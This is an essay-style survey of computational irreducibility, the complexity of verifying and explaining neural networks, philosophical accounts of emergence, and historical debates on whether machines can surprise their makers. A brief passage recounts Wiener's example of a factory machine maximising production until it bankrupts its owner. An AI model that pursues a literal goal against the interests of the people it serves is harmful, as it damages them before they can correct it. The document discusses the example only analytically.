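The definition requires every method to follow nearly the same path as the process. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no method can then be faster by more than a constant factor. Any program that computes an irreducible process can be combined with the helper, which runs each time an intermediate result appears. The combined program writes down every state, so it is an enumerating machine and needs at least about *T*(*n*) steps. The helper adds only a negligible number of steps, so the original program must take about as long.

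No one has proved that any process satisfies this definition. Zwirn and Delahaye listed Rule 30, Rule 110, the logistic map with a limited number of digits, and the sequence of prime numbers as candidates. In 2023 Zwirn added others, including a count of how many Game of Life patterns are still alive after *n* steps, and wrote that whether any irreducible function exists was an open problem. The prime numbers are a poor candidate because, for large *n*, number theorists can find the *n*th prime in far fewer than *n* steps, which is too few to list all the earlier primes.

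A program's appearance is a bad guide to whether its output can be predicted without running it. Simulating the cellular automaton Rule 158 from one black cell for 1,000 rows takes about a million cell updates. However, its even-numbered rows repeat 1110 and end in a 1, and its odd-numbered rows are 111 followed by repetitions of 0011. Anyone who notices this pattern can write down all 2,001 cells of row 1,000 directly.

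Israeli and Goldenfeld called Rule 110 irreducible because it can carry out any computation, but that ability concerns all possible starting rows. Zwirn and Delahaye ask about the history that follows from a single black cell, which might be easier to predict. Zwirn's *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports that work by Reisinger and colleagues suggests irreducibility may also depend on how people describe a problem.

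A weaker limit on speed does have a proof. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems can be solved in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*² steps. Its proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument. A program simulates a supposedly fast predictor for a limited time and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Zwirn and Delahaye use the theorem to show that nobody can greatly speed up a universal machine, one that runs any program it receives. Running programs on such a faster machine would speed up all of them, including programs for problems that the theorem shows cannot be solved that quickly. This rules out a shortcut that works for all programs, though a particular program may still have one.

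### Whether irreducibility prevents prediction

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that even if someone proved a system irreducible, it might still be predictable in every sense that matters to scientists. On his analysis, irreducibility rules out prediction only for all cases at once, over unlimited time, or with perfect precision, and even the best scientific predictions don't meet those standards.

His main example is a count of bacteria. One bacterium divides in two, both daughters divide, and so on for *n* generations with no deaths. He compares these ways of finding the total:

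| Algorithm | Method | Work for 16 generations |
|---|---|---|
| A | In each generation, add one for every bacterium present | 65,535 additions |
| B | Double the total once per generation | 16 doublings |
| C | Calculate 2ⁿ directly by repeated squaring | 4 squarings (2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536) |

All three algorithms give 65,536. A's work grows like 2ⁿ, B's like *n* and C's like log *n*, so B can predict the result of A, and C can predict the result of both. Tabatabaei Ghomi then supposes that A and B are the only methods, which makes B irreducible by Zwirn and Delahaye's definition. He adds B′, which wastes some effort in every generation. Its work also grows in proportion to *n*, so under the theory it counts as equal to B, but B always finishes first and can predict it. Even A is faster than B′ for fewer than about ten generations, and the theory implies only that A will eventually be slower.

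This does show that irreducibility guarantees nothing about short runs, since one can't tell from a theorem about growth rates at what *n* it begins to matter. But B's lead over B′ is a weak kind of prediction, because running B′ on a faster computer would give the same advantage. Zwirn and Delahaye are right to exclude such differences. They cite a theorem that any Turing machine can be redesigned to run faster by any constant factor, apart from the time needed to read its input. If this kind of lead counted as prediction, every long computation would be predictable.

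Algorithm C illustrates a different point. Zwirn and Delahaye's candidates for irreducibility included the powers of 2 written in base 10. Writing out every power up to 2ⁿ takes on the order of *n*² single-digit operations. Repeated squaring reaches 2ⁿ without computing most of the smaller powers, and with the fastest known multiplication methods it takes on the order of *n* log *n* operations. This candidate therefore also fails their definition, and the bacteria count is not irreducible.

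Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument that prediction comes in degrees is stronger. Weather forecasters often use the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened for each forecast, then averages these sums over all forecasts. In his example with two outcomes, rain or no rain, 0 is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. A forecaster who is right on 60% of days scores 0.48 if she states 60% confidence each time, and 0.66 if she states 90%. Someone who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.5.

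How much the lower standard helps depends on the question. One can forecast with some confidence that about half of the next million cells in Rule 30's centre column will be black. For one particular distant cell, no known quick method does better than giving black a probability of 0.5. Irreducibility would not by definition make either forecast impossible, but the graded view doesn't provide a way to make the second one.

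Tabatabaei Ghomi also considers NP-hard problems, which some writers have used to define irreducibility. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. An example is finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi repeats an estimate that a computer using every atom in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries to solve this for 100 towns, but replies that approximate solutions are often quick to find and good enough.

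That estimate assumes the computer tries every route, which isn't necessary. In 2006 researchers found the exact shortest tour for a problem with 85,900 stops. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as problems grow, so people can still solve some large and useful problems exactly.

Approximation also has limits. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in his blog *Shtetl-Optimized* that the conjecture implies that, for many problems, even an approximation slightly better than a standard method gives is NP-hard. One example is splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The standard method guarantees about 88% of the best possible number, and guaranteeing more is NP-hard. The problem therefore becomes easier if 88% is enough, as Tabatabaei Ghomi would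 expect, but it remains NP-hard if the standard is lowered only from 100% to 95%.

His objection therefore shows that "irreducible" does not imply "unpredictable". It does not show that a useful approximate forecast exists for any particular system, so someone still has to find one.

### Neural networks that always halt

A feed-forward network, in which signals pass once from input to output, performs a fixed number of additions and multiplications and then stops, so the halting problem and Rice's theorem do not apply to it. A language model runs its network many times to write a text, but this process is also finite if the text's length is limited.

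Running the network gives its response to one input, but establishing what it does across all inputs, such as whether any input produces a certain output, is much harder. A network with 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible cases. Checking 10²⁴ of them per second would take about 5 × 10⁴⁸ times the age of the universe. Halting is guaranteed and every answer is computable in principle, but nobody could finish checking every case.

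*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of neuron that passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. It showed that checking whether some input to such a network meets a given condition and leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete, meaning that it is both NP-hard and in NP. Even a method that avoids checking every case therefore cannot be quick for all such networks unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem in NP has a quick solution.

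A simplified version of the proof shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are 1 if Anna, Ben and Carla come to a meeting and 0 if they stay away. The neuron

ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)

outputs 1 if none of them comes and 0 otherwise, so it detects a violation of the rule "at least one of these three must come". To require that Anna stay away or one of the others come, replace *a* with 1 − *a*. A network can have one such neuron for each rule and add up their outputs. Its final output is the number of broken rules. To ask whether the network can ever output 0 is to ask whether any guest list satisfies all the rules, which is the standard NP-complete problem 3-SAT.

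This network is fully transparent, since every neuron has a plain meaning and a person could explain the whole design in a minute. Yet no known method quickly answers the question for all networks of this kind. The problem is hard even without training, obscure weights or depth. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired some flaws in Katz and colleagues' original proof and showed that a single layer is enough to make the problem hard.

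Real networks can be easier to analyse than the worst case. Katz and colleagues tested 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each takes five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and has 300 ReLUs. Every ReLU is either active or inactive, which again gives up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Their program, Reluplex, treats the rest of the network as a set of linear equations and considers the two states of a ReLU separately only when necessary. It proved that several safety properties hold for all inputs in the specified range, and found inputs that violated some others. Access to the weights made it possible to guarantee behaviour in these networks that no amount of ordinary testing could have guaranteed.

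### Questions that are hard for simple models

If hardness can arise in a network in which every part is clear, it might also arise in the models that people usually recommend for their interpretability. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) investigates this by comparing three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that branches can rejoin. A linear classifier says yes if a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold. The third kind is a multilayer network of ReLUs. A problem is "easy" if it can be solved in polynomial time.

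| Question about the model | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* inputs reverse this decision? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle the decision, whatever the others are? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there any set of at most *k* inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

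A coNP-complete problem is an NP-complete problem with the yes and no answers swapped. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder than either, and #P-complete problems involve counting solutions instead of finding one.

The multilayer network does worst or joint worst on every question, which supports the common view that such networks are harder to interpret. But each of the simpler models also has a hard question. For decision diagrams, it is finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision, which is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. One can always read off the path that led to a decision, but the path may include irrelevant tests. Suppose a tree first tests income and then, on both branches, approves everyone who owns a house. A homeowner's path includes the income test, although owning a house was enough for approval. In a large tree, the shortest reason may combine answers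 from many branches in a way no single path shows.

For linear classifiers, the hard question is how many inputs the classifier labels positive. If the input features are items and the weights are their prices, this amounts to counting the different shopping baskets that cost at least a certain amount. Someone who can see every price still has no quick way to get the exact number. Barceló and colleagues show that the count is easy if the weights are small whole numbers, and that quick methods can approximate it in other cases.

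Approximate answers are not always easier to find than exact ones. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) studies sets of input values that settle a decision tree's output for most ways of filling in the other inputs, say 95%, instead of for all of them. When a set must work for all of them, one can quickly find a set from which nothing can be removed, although it may not be the smallest. No polynomial-time method can do even this when the set only has to work for most of them, unless P = NP. This is an exception to Tabatabaei Ghomi's suggestion that problems get easier when people ask for less than perfection.

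All these results describe how the work grows with the size of the model. A tree with twelve yes-or-no inputs has only 4,096 cases, so a computer can answer every question in the table by checking them all. The results are evidence that large transparent models can be unpredictable in some respects, but not that small ones can.

### How secure the assumptions are

The theorems of Turing, Rice and Legg don't depend on any unproved assumption. The results on networks and explanations do, because NP-complete problems are only known to be hard if P ≠ NP. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (Basu and Sabin, 28 November 2026) reported that the question was still publicly unsettled and that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. It also noted that even a proof of P = NP might not provide a method fast enough to use.

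A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has recently turned out to be false. The hypothesis was, roughly, that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, *n*. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. The notation in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. Estimates of difficulty that relied on the hypothesis are no longer justified. But the new algorithms are not known to run in polynomial time, so NP-complete problems may still be hard.

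These results also don help anyone check a real network. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves its best bound tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Tabatabaei Ghomi's warning about growth rates applies here in the opposite direction, because a process can have a shortcut in theory that no one could use.

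In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson wrote in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the new proof raised it to 96%.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would show only that some cases are hard, and the networks people build might not be among them. Cryptographers also study problems they believe are hard even in typical cases. Their results show that, if those beliefs are right, some behaviour can be infeasible to find even with white-box access.

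## Philosophical arguments on whether emergence depends on ignorance

When people call a system's behaviour emergent, they may be describing the system, or they may only mean that nobody has explained the behaviour yet. In the second sense, emergence depends on ignorance by definition, so a fully understood system cannot show it. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1920s, at first over chemistry and life and later over computer programs.

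### Unknown laws

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, called a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of the parts in isolation and in other combinations. His example was silver chloride. Chemists of the time could not work out its properties by studying silver, chlorine and many other compounds of each, so they had to examine a sample. Broad accepted that the two elements fully determine those properties, but thought the law connecting them with the compound might not follow from any more general law. By contrast, he argued, someone who has never seen a clock, but knows how it is built and how springs and rigid bodies behave, can predict exactly what it will do.

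In Broad's account, a compound's property remains emergent even when people learn more about the compound. After studying one sample of silver chloride, chemists can predict how the next will behave, but they still cannot deduce that behaviour from the elements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* notes that Broad used an epistemological test (what someone could deduce) for a condition he meant as metaphysical (how the world is). He imagined an archangel who had unlimited mathematical powers and could perceive atoms. As Closer To Truth's *Broad's Emergent Mind and Psychic Psi Factors* retells it, the archangel could deduce the microscopic structure of ammonia but not its smell.

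Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim replied in 1948 that calling a property emergent makes sense only if one specifies what counts as a part, which facts about the parts one may use, and which theory one has. The volume of a brick wall follows from the volumes of its bricks, but not from the volumes of its molecules. The voltage of a set of batteries depends on how they are connected as well as on the voltage of each. On this view, a property is emergent relative to a theory if one cannot use that theory to deduce it from the chosen facts about the parts. A property can therefore stop being emergent when scientists find a better theory. Hempel and Oppenheim also denied that chemists always have to observe a substance before they can know its properties. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used patterns among the known elements to predict the existence of germanium and several properties of its compounds,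 and chemists discovered the element in 1886. Scientific findings have mostly supported Hempel and Oppenheim. In 1927, for example, Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind together.

Nothing in the Game of Life is emergent on either account. The parts are the cells, the theory is the update rule, and everything that happens follows from the rule and the starting pattern, so Broad would have to class it with clocks. The same reasoning applies to a trained neural network. Each neuron does the same arithmetic inside the network as it would alone, and anyone with the weights can calculate every output. The network's abilities are emergent only relative to incomplete information, such as knowledge of its design but not its weights. Since neither transparent programs nor large neural networks show emergence in these older senses, the older senses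 cannot explain why either kind of system surprises people.

### Derivable only by simulation

Bedau designed weak emergence for systems of this kind. He wanted emergent phenomena to come entirely from underlying processes but still be in some way independent of them. He rejected strong emergence, the idea that a whole can influence its parts in ways that do not come from the parts, as "uncomfortably like magic" and of little use to science.

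His definition concerns a system *S* made of small parts and a rule *D* that governs how the parts' states change. A large-scale state *P* of *S* is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive *P* from *D* and the external conditions of *S*, but only by simulation. In a closed system without chance, the only external condition is the starting state. Simulating means applying *D* repeatedly and checking whether *P* occurs.

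Bedau insists that the word "only" in his definition is metaphysical, meaning that it concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. If someone discovered a formula that gives the fate of the R pentomino in the Game of Life directly, Bedau would conclude that the property had never been weakly emergent, whereas Hempel and Oppenheim hold that a new theory can make an emergent property stop being emergent. Bedau also imagines a supercalculator of the sort Pierre-Simon Laplace described, able to compute the future of the universe. She would still have to simulate the Game of Life, though she would do it much faster than we do.

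Weakly emergent behaviour is predictable in principle because a simulation gives the right answer, and Bedau acknowledges that he departs from Broad here. He adds that some people would not count watching a process unfold step by step as prediction.

People can also anticipate weakly emergent behaviour without simulating the specific case. For most random starting patterns in the Game of Life, nobody can tell in advance whether a glider will soon appear. But someone who has run many such patterns knows how often one does and can use that frequency to forecast the next run.

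A more impressive example comes from Norman Packard's model of evolution, in which simulated creatures search for food on a grid and pass on their search strategies with occasional mutations. In runs with fixed mutation rates, populations did best at rates just below the point where the gene pool became disordered, which lay between about 0.001 and 0.01. Bedau and his colleagues suggested that such rates best balance keeping good strategies against trying new ones. They then let the mutation rate evolve, and it fell towards this range, as they expected. They also expected the rate to rise if the creatures suddenly needed new strategies. When they scrambled every creature's strategy partway through one run, the average mutation rate rose sharply, then fell again after the population recovered.

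Bedau says that simulation is the only way to derive these large-scale patterns from the rules. The researchers still predicted their general form from earlier runs and a hypothesis about what drives evolution. A property can therefore be weakly emergent without being surprising.

### Whether weak emergence is in the mind

Bedau (2008), in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, considers three reasons to think that weak emergence is only a feature of how people see things. Some philosophers would count only strong emergence as real. Others suspect that people call behaviour emergent because they do not know its simpler explanation. A third suspicion is that "complex" just means too complex for humans. Bedau answers that weak emergence is a particular kind of complex pattern in the network of small-scale causes, and that this network exists whether or not anyone studies it.

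The suspicion that emergence depends on ignorance has some force against particular claims. Bedau admits that he knows no proof that predicting the R pentomino's fate requires simulation, but says the claim has good empirical support. Part of that support is that nobody has found a shortcut, which could be due to our limitations. This limits how sure we can be that the R pentomino is weakly emergent, but it doesn't make weak emergence itself a kind of ignorance, just as a doctor's uncertainty about a diagnosis doesn't make the disease a state of the doctor's mind.

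Alan Baker agrees that the definition is objective. He compares it with the definition of an irrational number as one that nobody can write as a ratio of two whole numbers, which does not depend on how good anyone is at mathematics. But he questions the boundary between simulation and other kinds of derivation. The Game of Life has an infinite grid, so no simulation of the R pentomino updates every cell. People leave out the empty regions because they can work out that a dead cell with no live neighbours stays dead. Once the pattern has settled, they have to stop simulating and reason about the remaining pieces, because no finite simulation can show that a pattern will never start growing again. Simulation alone therefore can't establish Bedau's own example. One can reply that simulation is still an essential part of the derivation, but one then has to specify in the definition how large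 a part it must be.

Baker also derives the result without simulation, by arguing that this pattern is an R pentomino, that R pentominoes stop growing, and that this one will therefore stop growing. The argument is valid but useless to anyone who does not already know the answer. Requiring a method that works for many cases would exclude it, much as Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility requires a method that computes every state in a sequence.

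### Patterns and noise

In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that Bedau's definition is too broad because it includes random-looking states with no apparent pattern. If a cellular automaton turns one patternless grid into another, and only simulation can show what the second grid will be, the definition counts the result as weakly emergent. Berenstain therefore adds the condition that the large-scale state must be algorithmically compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a list of every cell.

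One of Berenstain's examples is a grid of 144 cells, 28 of them black. Listing the colour of each cell takes 144 bits. She says that naming only the black cells would take 29 bits, but that is too few to specify where they are. A code that numbers all the possible arrangements of 28 black cells needs about 100 bits, so the grid is still compressible.

The new condition excludes less than it seems to. Berenstain measures a state's compressibility by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Row 1,000,000 of Rule 30 has 2,000,001 cells and looks largely random, but a very short program produces it by starting from one black cell and applying the rule a million times. The row is therefore highly compressible, and it counts as weakly emergent if no shortcut exists. The same applies to any simple rule with a simple starting state. The condition can exclude noise only if the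 starting state or some outside influence contains a lot of randomness.

Berenstain also applies her idea to prediction, following the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross in requiring that a real pattern support predictions about unobserved cases. Many curves fit a stock's past prices, but an analyst wants one that will also fit future prices. Gliders meet this requirement because anyone who recognises one can predict where it will be in 400 steps if nothing gets in its way. On this account, emergence requires some predictability at the larger scale.

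She also responds to an objection by Jessica Wilson, whose *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024) reserves metaphysical emergence for things that depend on their parts but are distinct from them and have effects of their own. The need for simulation does not establish this, since a glider could be nothing more than its cells even if there is no shortcut to simulating it. Berenstain answers that failures of derivation can reveal more than human limits. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that a program could list implies every truth of arithmetic, and a cleverer mathematician could not get around this. Her reply shows that underivability can be objective, but not that a glider is anything more than its cells. Wilson's objection can stand without affecting whether an informed observer can fail to foresee a program's behaviour, since that requires only objective underivability.

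### Opacity by definition

The best argument that emergence always involves opacity starts from Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a process is opaque to anyone who does not know all its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that matter for knowing how it reaches its result. He applied this to computer simulations, which perform far more steps than anyone can follow, and Berenstain quotes his description of this as "essential epistemic opacity". The argument goes as follows:

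1. People can derive a weakly emergent property only by simulation.
2. The simulation has too many steps for anyone to go through them all.
3. The steps are epistemically relevant elements of the process.
4. The process is therefore opaque to everyone, including the person who wrote the program.

Bedau himself says that such derivations can be too detailed for anyone to survey. If the argument is right, the R pentomino is not a counterexample to the claim that unpredictability requires opacity, because the process was opaque to Conway even though he had invented the rules.

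The argument's second step is not always true. In one of Bedau's random starting patterns, a glider is already forming by step 26, and a patient person could work that out on paper. The definition of weak emergence sets no minimum length for a simulation. A defender can reasonably limit the argument to long simulations, since people find their results hardest to foresee.

The third step is more doubtful. Stein and Raidl cite Claus Beisbart's complaint that "epistemically relevant" is vague. The term may cover all the choices that go into a model, such as its parameter values, or only the steps of the computation. If it covers every step, ordinary multiplication can be opaque. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million single-digit products, and nobody can keep track of them all. Yet any mathematician can explain the method completely and check any step. The last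 digit of the result is also easy to predict, because it depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

Humphreys's use of "opacity" is reasonable, since scientists who rely on a simulation have to trust many steps that nobody has checked, and it helps to have a name for this. But under this definition, "emergence requires opacity" means little more than that people cannot follow very long processes. Publishing the code or explaining it better would not remove this opacity, because neither shortens the process.

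The claim that opacity is necessary is more informative, and evidence can count against it, if opacity means failing to understand a system's parts and rules. Researchers can explain a system to people who do not understand it and see whether they can then predict its behaviour. With Antihydra, people found the simple arithmetic behind the machine and still could not settle whether it halts. Antihydra would count as opaque both before and after that discovery under Humphreys's definition, which therefore would not reflect what people had learned.

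### Complexity as a cause of opacity

People usually blame surprising behaviour on opacity. Stein and Raidl suggest a different order, in which complex behaviour makes the training of neural networks opaque. They call this learning opacity, meaning that researchers do not understand how the weights develop during training, even with full access to the process. They attribute it to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems:

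| Property | How it appears in training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to initial conditions | The method of choosing the starting weights affects the result | A network learned with one method and failed with another that differed in a single number. In a different study, the choice of method changed the error rate by up to 12 percentage points |
| Feedback | The correction to each weight depends on the other weights, and then affects their later corrections | Researchers have struggled to find a usable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop |
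| Sensitivity to context | The content and order of the training data affect the result | An invisible change to one training image reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Training on simple shapes before more varied ones changed how well a network classified new shapes |

The evidence on starting weights concerns the method of choosing them, not their exact values. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, by Vladimír Havlík, cites a study on the effect of exact values, which found that changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth could have as much effect as choosing all the weights again at random.

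All this makes a good case that full access is not enough to foresee the course of training, but it is less clear that the three properties are the reason. A short calculation explains why one method failed in the experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues. Suppose each neuron in a layer of ReLUs has *n* inputs, and the starting weights are random with an average of zero and a variance (a measure of spread) of *s*. The layer then multiplies the average squared size of the signal by about *ns*/2. If *s* = 1/*n*, this average halves at every layer, and after 30 layers about a billionth of it is left. If *s* = 2/*n*, it stays about the same. He and colleagues used this calculation to choose their method. Training was sensitive to the choice, but people who understood the network could tell which choice would work.

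The example of the altered image has a similar weakness. Stein and Raidl point out that researchers could not see the change by looking at the picture, but the researchers who made the change had used their access to the network to calculate what would affect its answers. The example therefore shows the limits of eyesight more than the limits of white-box access.

A toy network can be sensitive to its starting weights and have feedback, and still be easy to predict. Suppose it has two weights, *u* and *v*, and multiplies its input by both. Its only training example has an input of 1 and a correct output of 1. With the loss ½(*uv* − 1)², gradient descent changes the weights together at each step:

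*u* ← *u* + *η*(1 − *uv*)*v*

*v* ← *v* + *η*(1 − *uv*)*u*

Each weight's correction depends on the other weight, which is feedback. If *u* starts at 0.11 and *v* at −0.10, and the learning rate *η* is small, both end up close to 1. If they start at 0.10 and −0.11, both end up close to −1. A change of 0.01 in each starting weight reverses the sign of both final weights. But adding the two lines gives

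*u* + *v* ← (*u* + *v*)(1 + *η*(1 − *uv*))

As long as *uv* is below 1, the sum moves away from zero and keeps its sign, so one can tell from the starting sum where the weights will end up, without running the training. The two trained networks give the same answers, since −1 times −1 is 1, so large differences in the weights need not mean any difference in behaviour.

Large networks have no such simple solution, so the number of weights and the complexity of the data must matter as well. Stein and Raidl recognise that a simpler description may exist at a larger scale. Their example is a standard predator-prey model, which describes how the two populations change without following each hunt. They suggest looking for a suitable scale at which to describe neural networks too.

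Their conclusion also depends on what they mean by understanding. For two of the three properties, the starting weights and the data, they use pragmatic understanding, which a scientist has if she can foresee a system's characteristic behaviour without exact calculation and can control it. Someone who cannot foresee what training will do therefore lacks understanding by definition. This definition is also hard to reconcile with their claim that learning opacity is not due to cognitive limitation, since a being with greater abilities might foresee at a glance what we have to calculate.

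Even so, the order of dependence they propose matters. If complexity causes both opacity and unpredictability, the two could always occur together without one producing the other. A better explanation of the training algorithm might then do little to make its results easier to predict, while making training less complex might reduce both problems.

### Language models as emergent systems

Havlík argues that the abilities of language models are emergent in much the same way as patterns in cellular automata. He describes the development of these models as "creation without understanding". Engineers know how each neuron works, but they cannot work out from individual neurons what the whole network will be able to do, or trace an ability back to the activity of the neurons. According to Havlík, the only way to find out which abilities training will produce is to train the model, and he compares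 this to the need for simulation in Bedau's account of emergence.

Havlík contrasts neural networks with traditional programs, whose rules people can trace and whose behaviour he calls fully predictable. But people can trace every step of a program, such as Antihydra, without being able to predict what it will do. Neural networks are also traceable, since anyone with the weights can follow each multiplication, and Havlík himself says that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic. People can more easily say what each step is for in a traditional program than in a neural network, but this difference doesn't determine which of them people can predict.

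Havlík also counts an ability as emergent because it belongs to the whole network and to no single neuron. This criterion is too weak to support his conclusion. A clock meets it too, since no single wheel can tell the time, and Broad used the clock as his example of something that is *not* emergent. The comparison with cellular automata is more promising, but it needs evidence that no shorter computation gives the same result. Havlík says only that predicting a network's abilities is very difficult and probably impossible. If he is right, language models would be unpredictable for the same reason as some fully transparent programs, and opacity would not be needed to explain their unpredictability.

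Some of the research he cites suggests that people may be able to predict part of this behaviour without such an explanation. This research compares the scaling laws of language models to the gas laws, which relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Scientists used the gas laws before they could connect them with the motion of molecules. Researchers can likewise use scaling laws to make forecasts without explaining what individual neurons do.

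## Philosophical arguments on inscrutability in artificial minds

Havlík describes language models as things that people create without understanding. Some philosophers go further and argue that a machine can create or think only if its makers cannot fully explain it. Otherwise, they argue, it is only following instructions, however much it surprises people. Others argue that a machine can outdo its makers, and so surprise them, even if they understand every part of it.

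### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people know how to order it to do. A later version of her claim was that a machine can never take us by surprise.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, rejected the claim that machines cannot surprise us, saying that they often surprised him. Usually he had not worked out what to expect, or had done so carelessly, for instance by assuming that two voltages were equal. A more careful calculation would have prevented these surprises, so they did not depend on the machine being opaque. He also argued that the claim rests on an often useful but false assumption, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything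 that follows from it. For example, people know all the rules of the Turing machine Antihydra but still cannot prove whether it halts.

Turing expected critics to say that his surprise at what machines did came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes the same creative act. His reply is fair, but it also suggests that surprise is a poor test of thinking. In 1970 nobody thought that the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern in Conway's Game of Life, had a mind, even though they could not foresee its fate.

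Turing also described a program he had written for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-digit number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. Someone who asked a question every two seconds for a thousand years would get through only about 16 billion of the 10¹⁶ possible numbers. In this case opacity was the obstacle, because the computer could carry out only about a thousand instructions in two seconds, and a patient person who had the program could have worked out any reply by hand. Turing wanted to show that failing to find rules behind someone's behaviour is no evidence that there are none. By the same reasoning, failing to predict a machine's behaviour is no evidence that it does more than follow rules.

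Turing also proposed building a simple "child" program and educating it. He thought its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The rules that the machine learns can change while the rules that govern learning stay fixed, just as gradient descent changes the weights of a modern neural network but does not itself change.

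On this account, opacity is a likely side effect of teaching a machine, but it does not prevent all prediction. Similarly, human teachers can often predict which pupils will pass an exam, although they know nothing about the pupils' neurons.

### Wiener and Samuel on machines that outplay their programmers

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a learning program that played checkers (draughts). His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program, after only 8 or 10 hours of machine play. Samuel gave the program the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature mattered, or even whether the feature was good or bad.

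Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described game-playing programs that score each possible move by a weighted sum of quantities such as pieces gained and mobility, then play the move with the highest score. From time to time, the programs review earlier games and change the weights to fit the games that were won.

Suppose a game-playing program must choose between a move that wins a piece but loses three points of mobility and one that gains two points of mobility. If a piece has a weight of 4 and mobility a weight of 1, the moves score 1 and 2, so the program plays the second. If learning raises the weight of a piece to 6, the scores become 3 and 2, and the program takes the piece. Anyone who reads the weights can follow both choices, but the programmer did not choose the new weight and may not have expected it.

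Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued that machines can overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them dangerous. He accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but worried that they might understand it too late, as a driver may hit a wall before having time to react. One of his examples was a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, which bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. This example does not really support his point about slow understanding, because the fault lies in the goal, and anyone who read the instruction to maximise production could have foreseen the unsold bottles.

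Samuel replied in *Science* that September that a machine "is not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules (extracts in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Samuel (1981) still disagreed with Wiener, and in draft comments on his work called his later concern about automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified.

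Samuel and Wiener agreed that checkers programs could beat the people who wrote them. Wiener was concerned with whether people can foresee a machine's behaviour in time, whereas Samuel's reply is about where that behaviour comes from. Samuel could be right about its origin without giving any reason to expect people to foresee it. His own program is evidence of this, since he supplied everything it started with and it still learned to outplay him.

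Wiener also gave an example of how knowing a program's design helps to predict its behaviour. The checkers programs were clumsy in the endgame because most of them used the same strategy throughout, while a nearly empty board calls for a different one. Someone who understood the design could have predicted this weakness without being able to predict any particular move.

### The Lovelace Test

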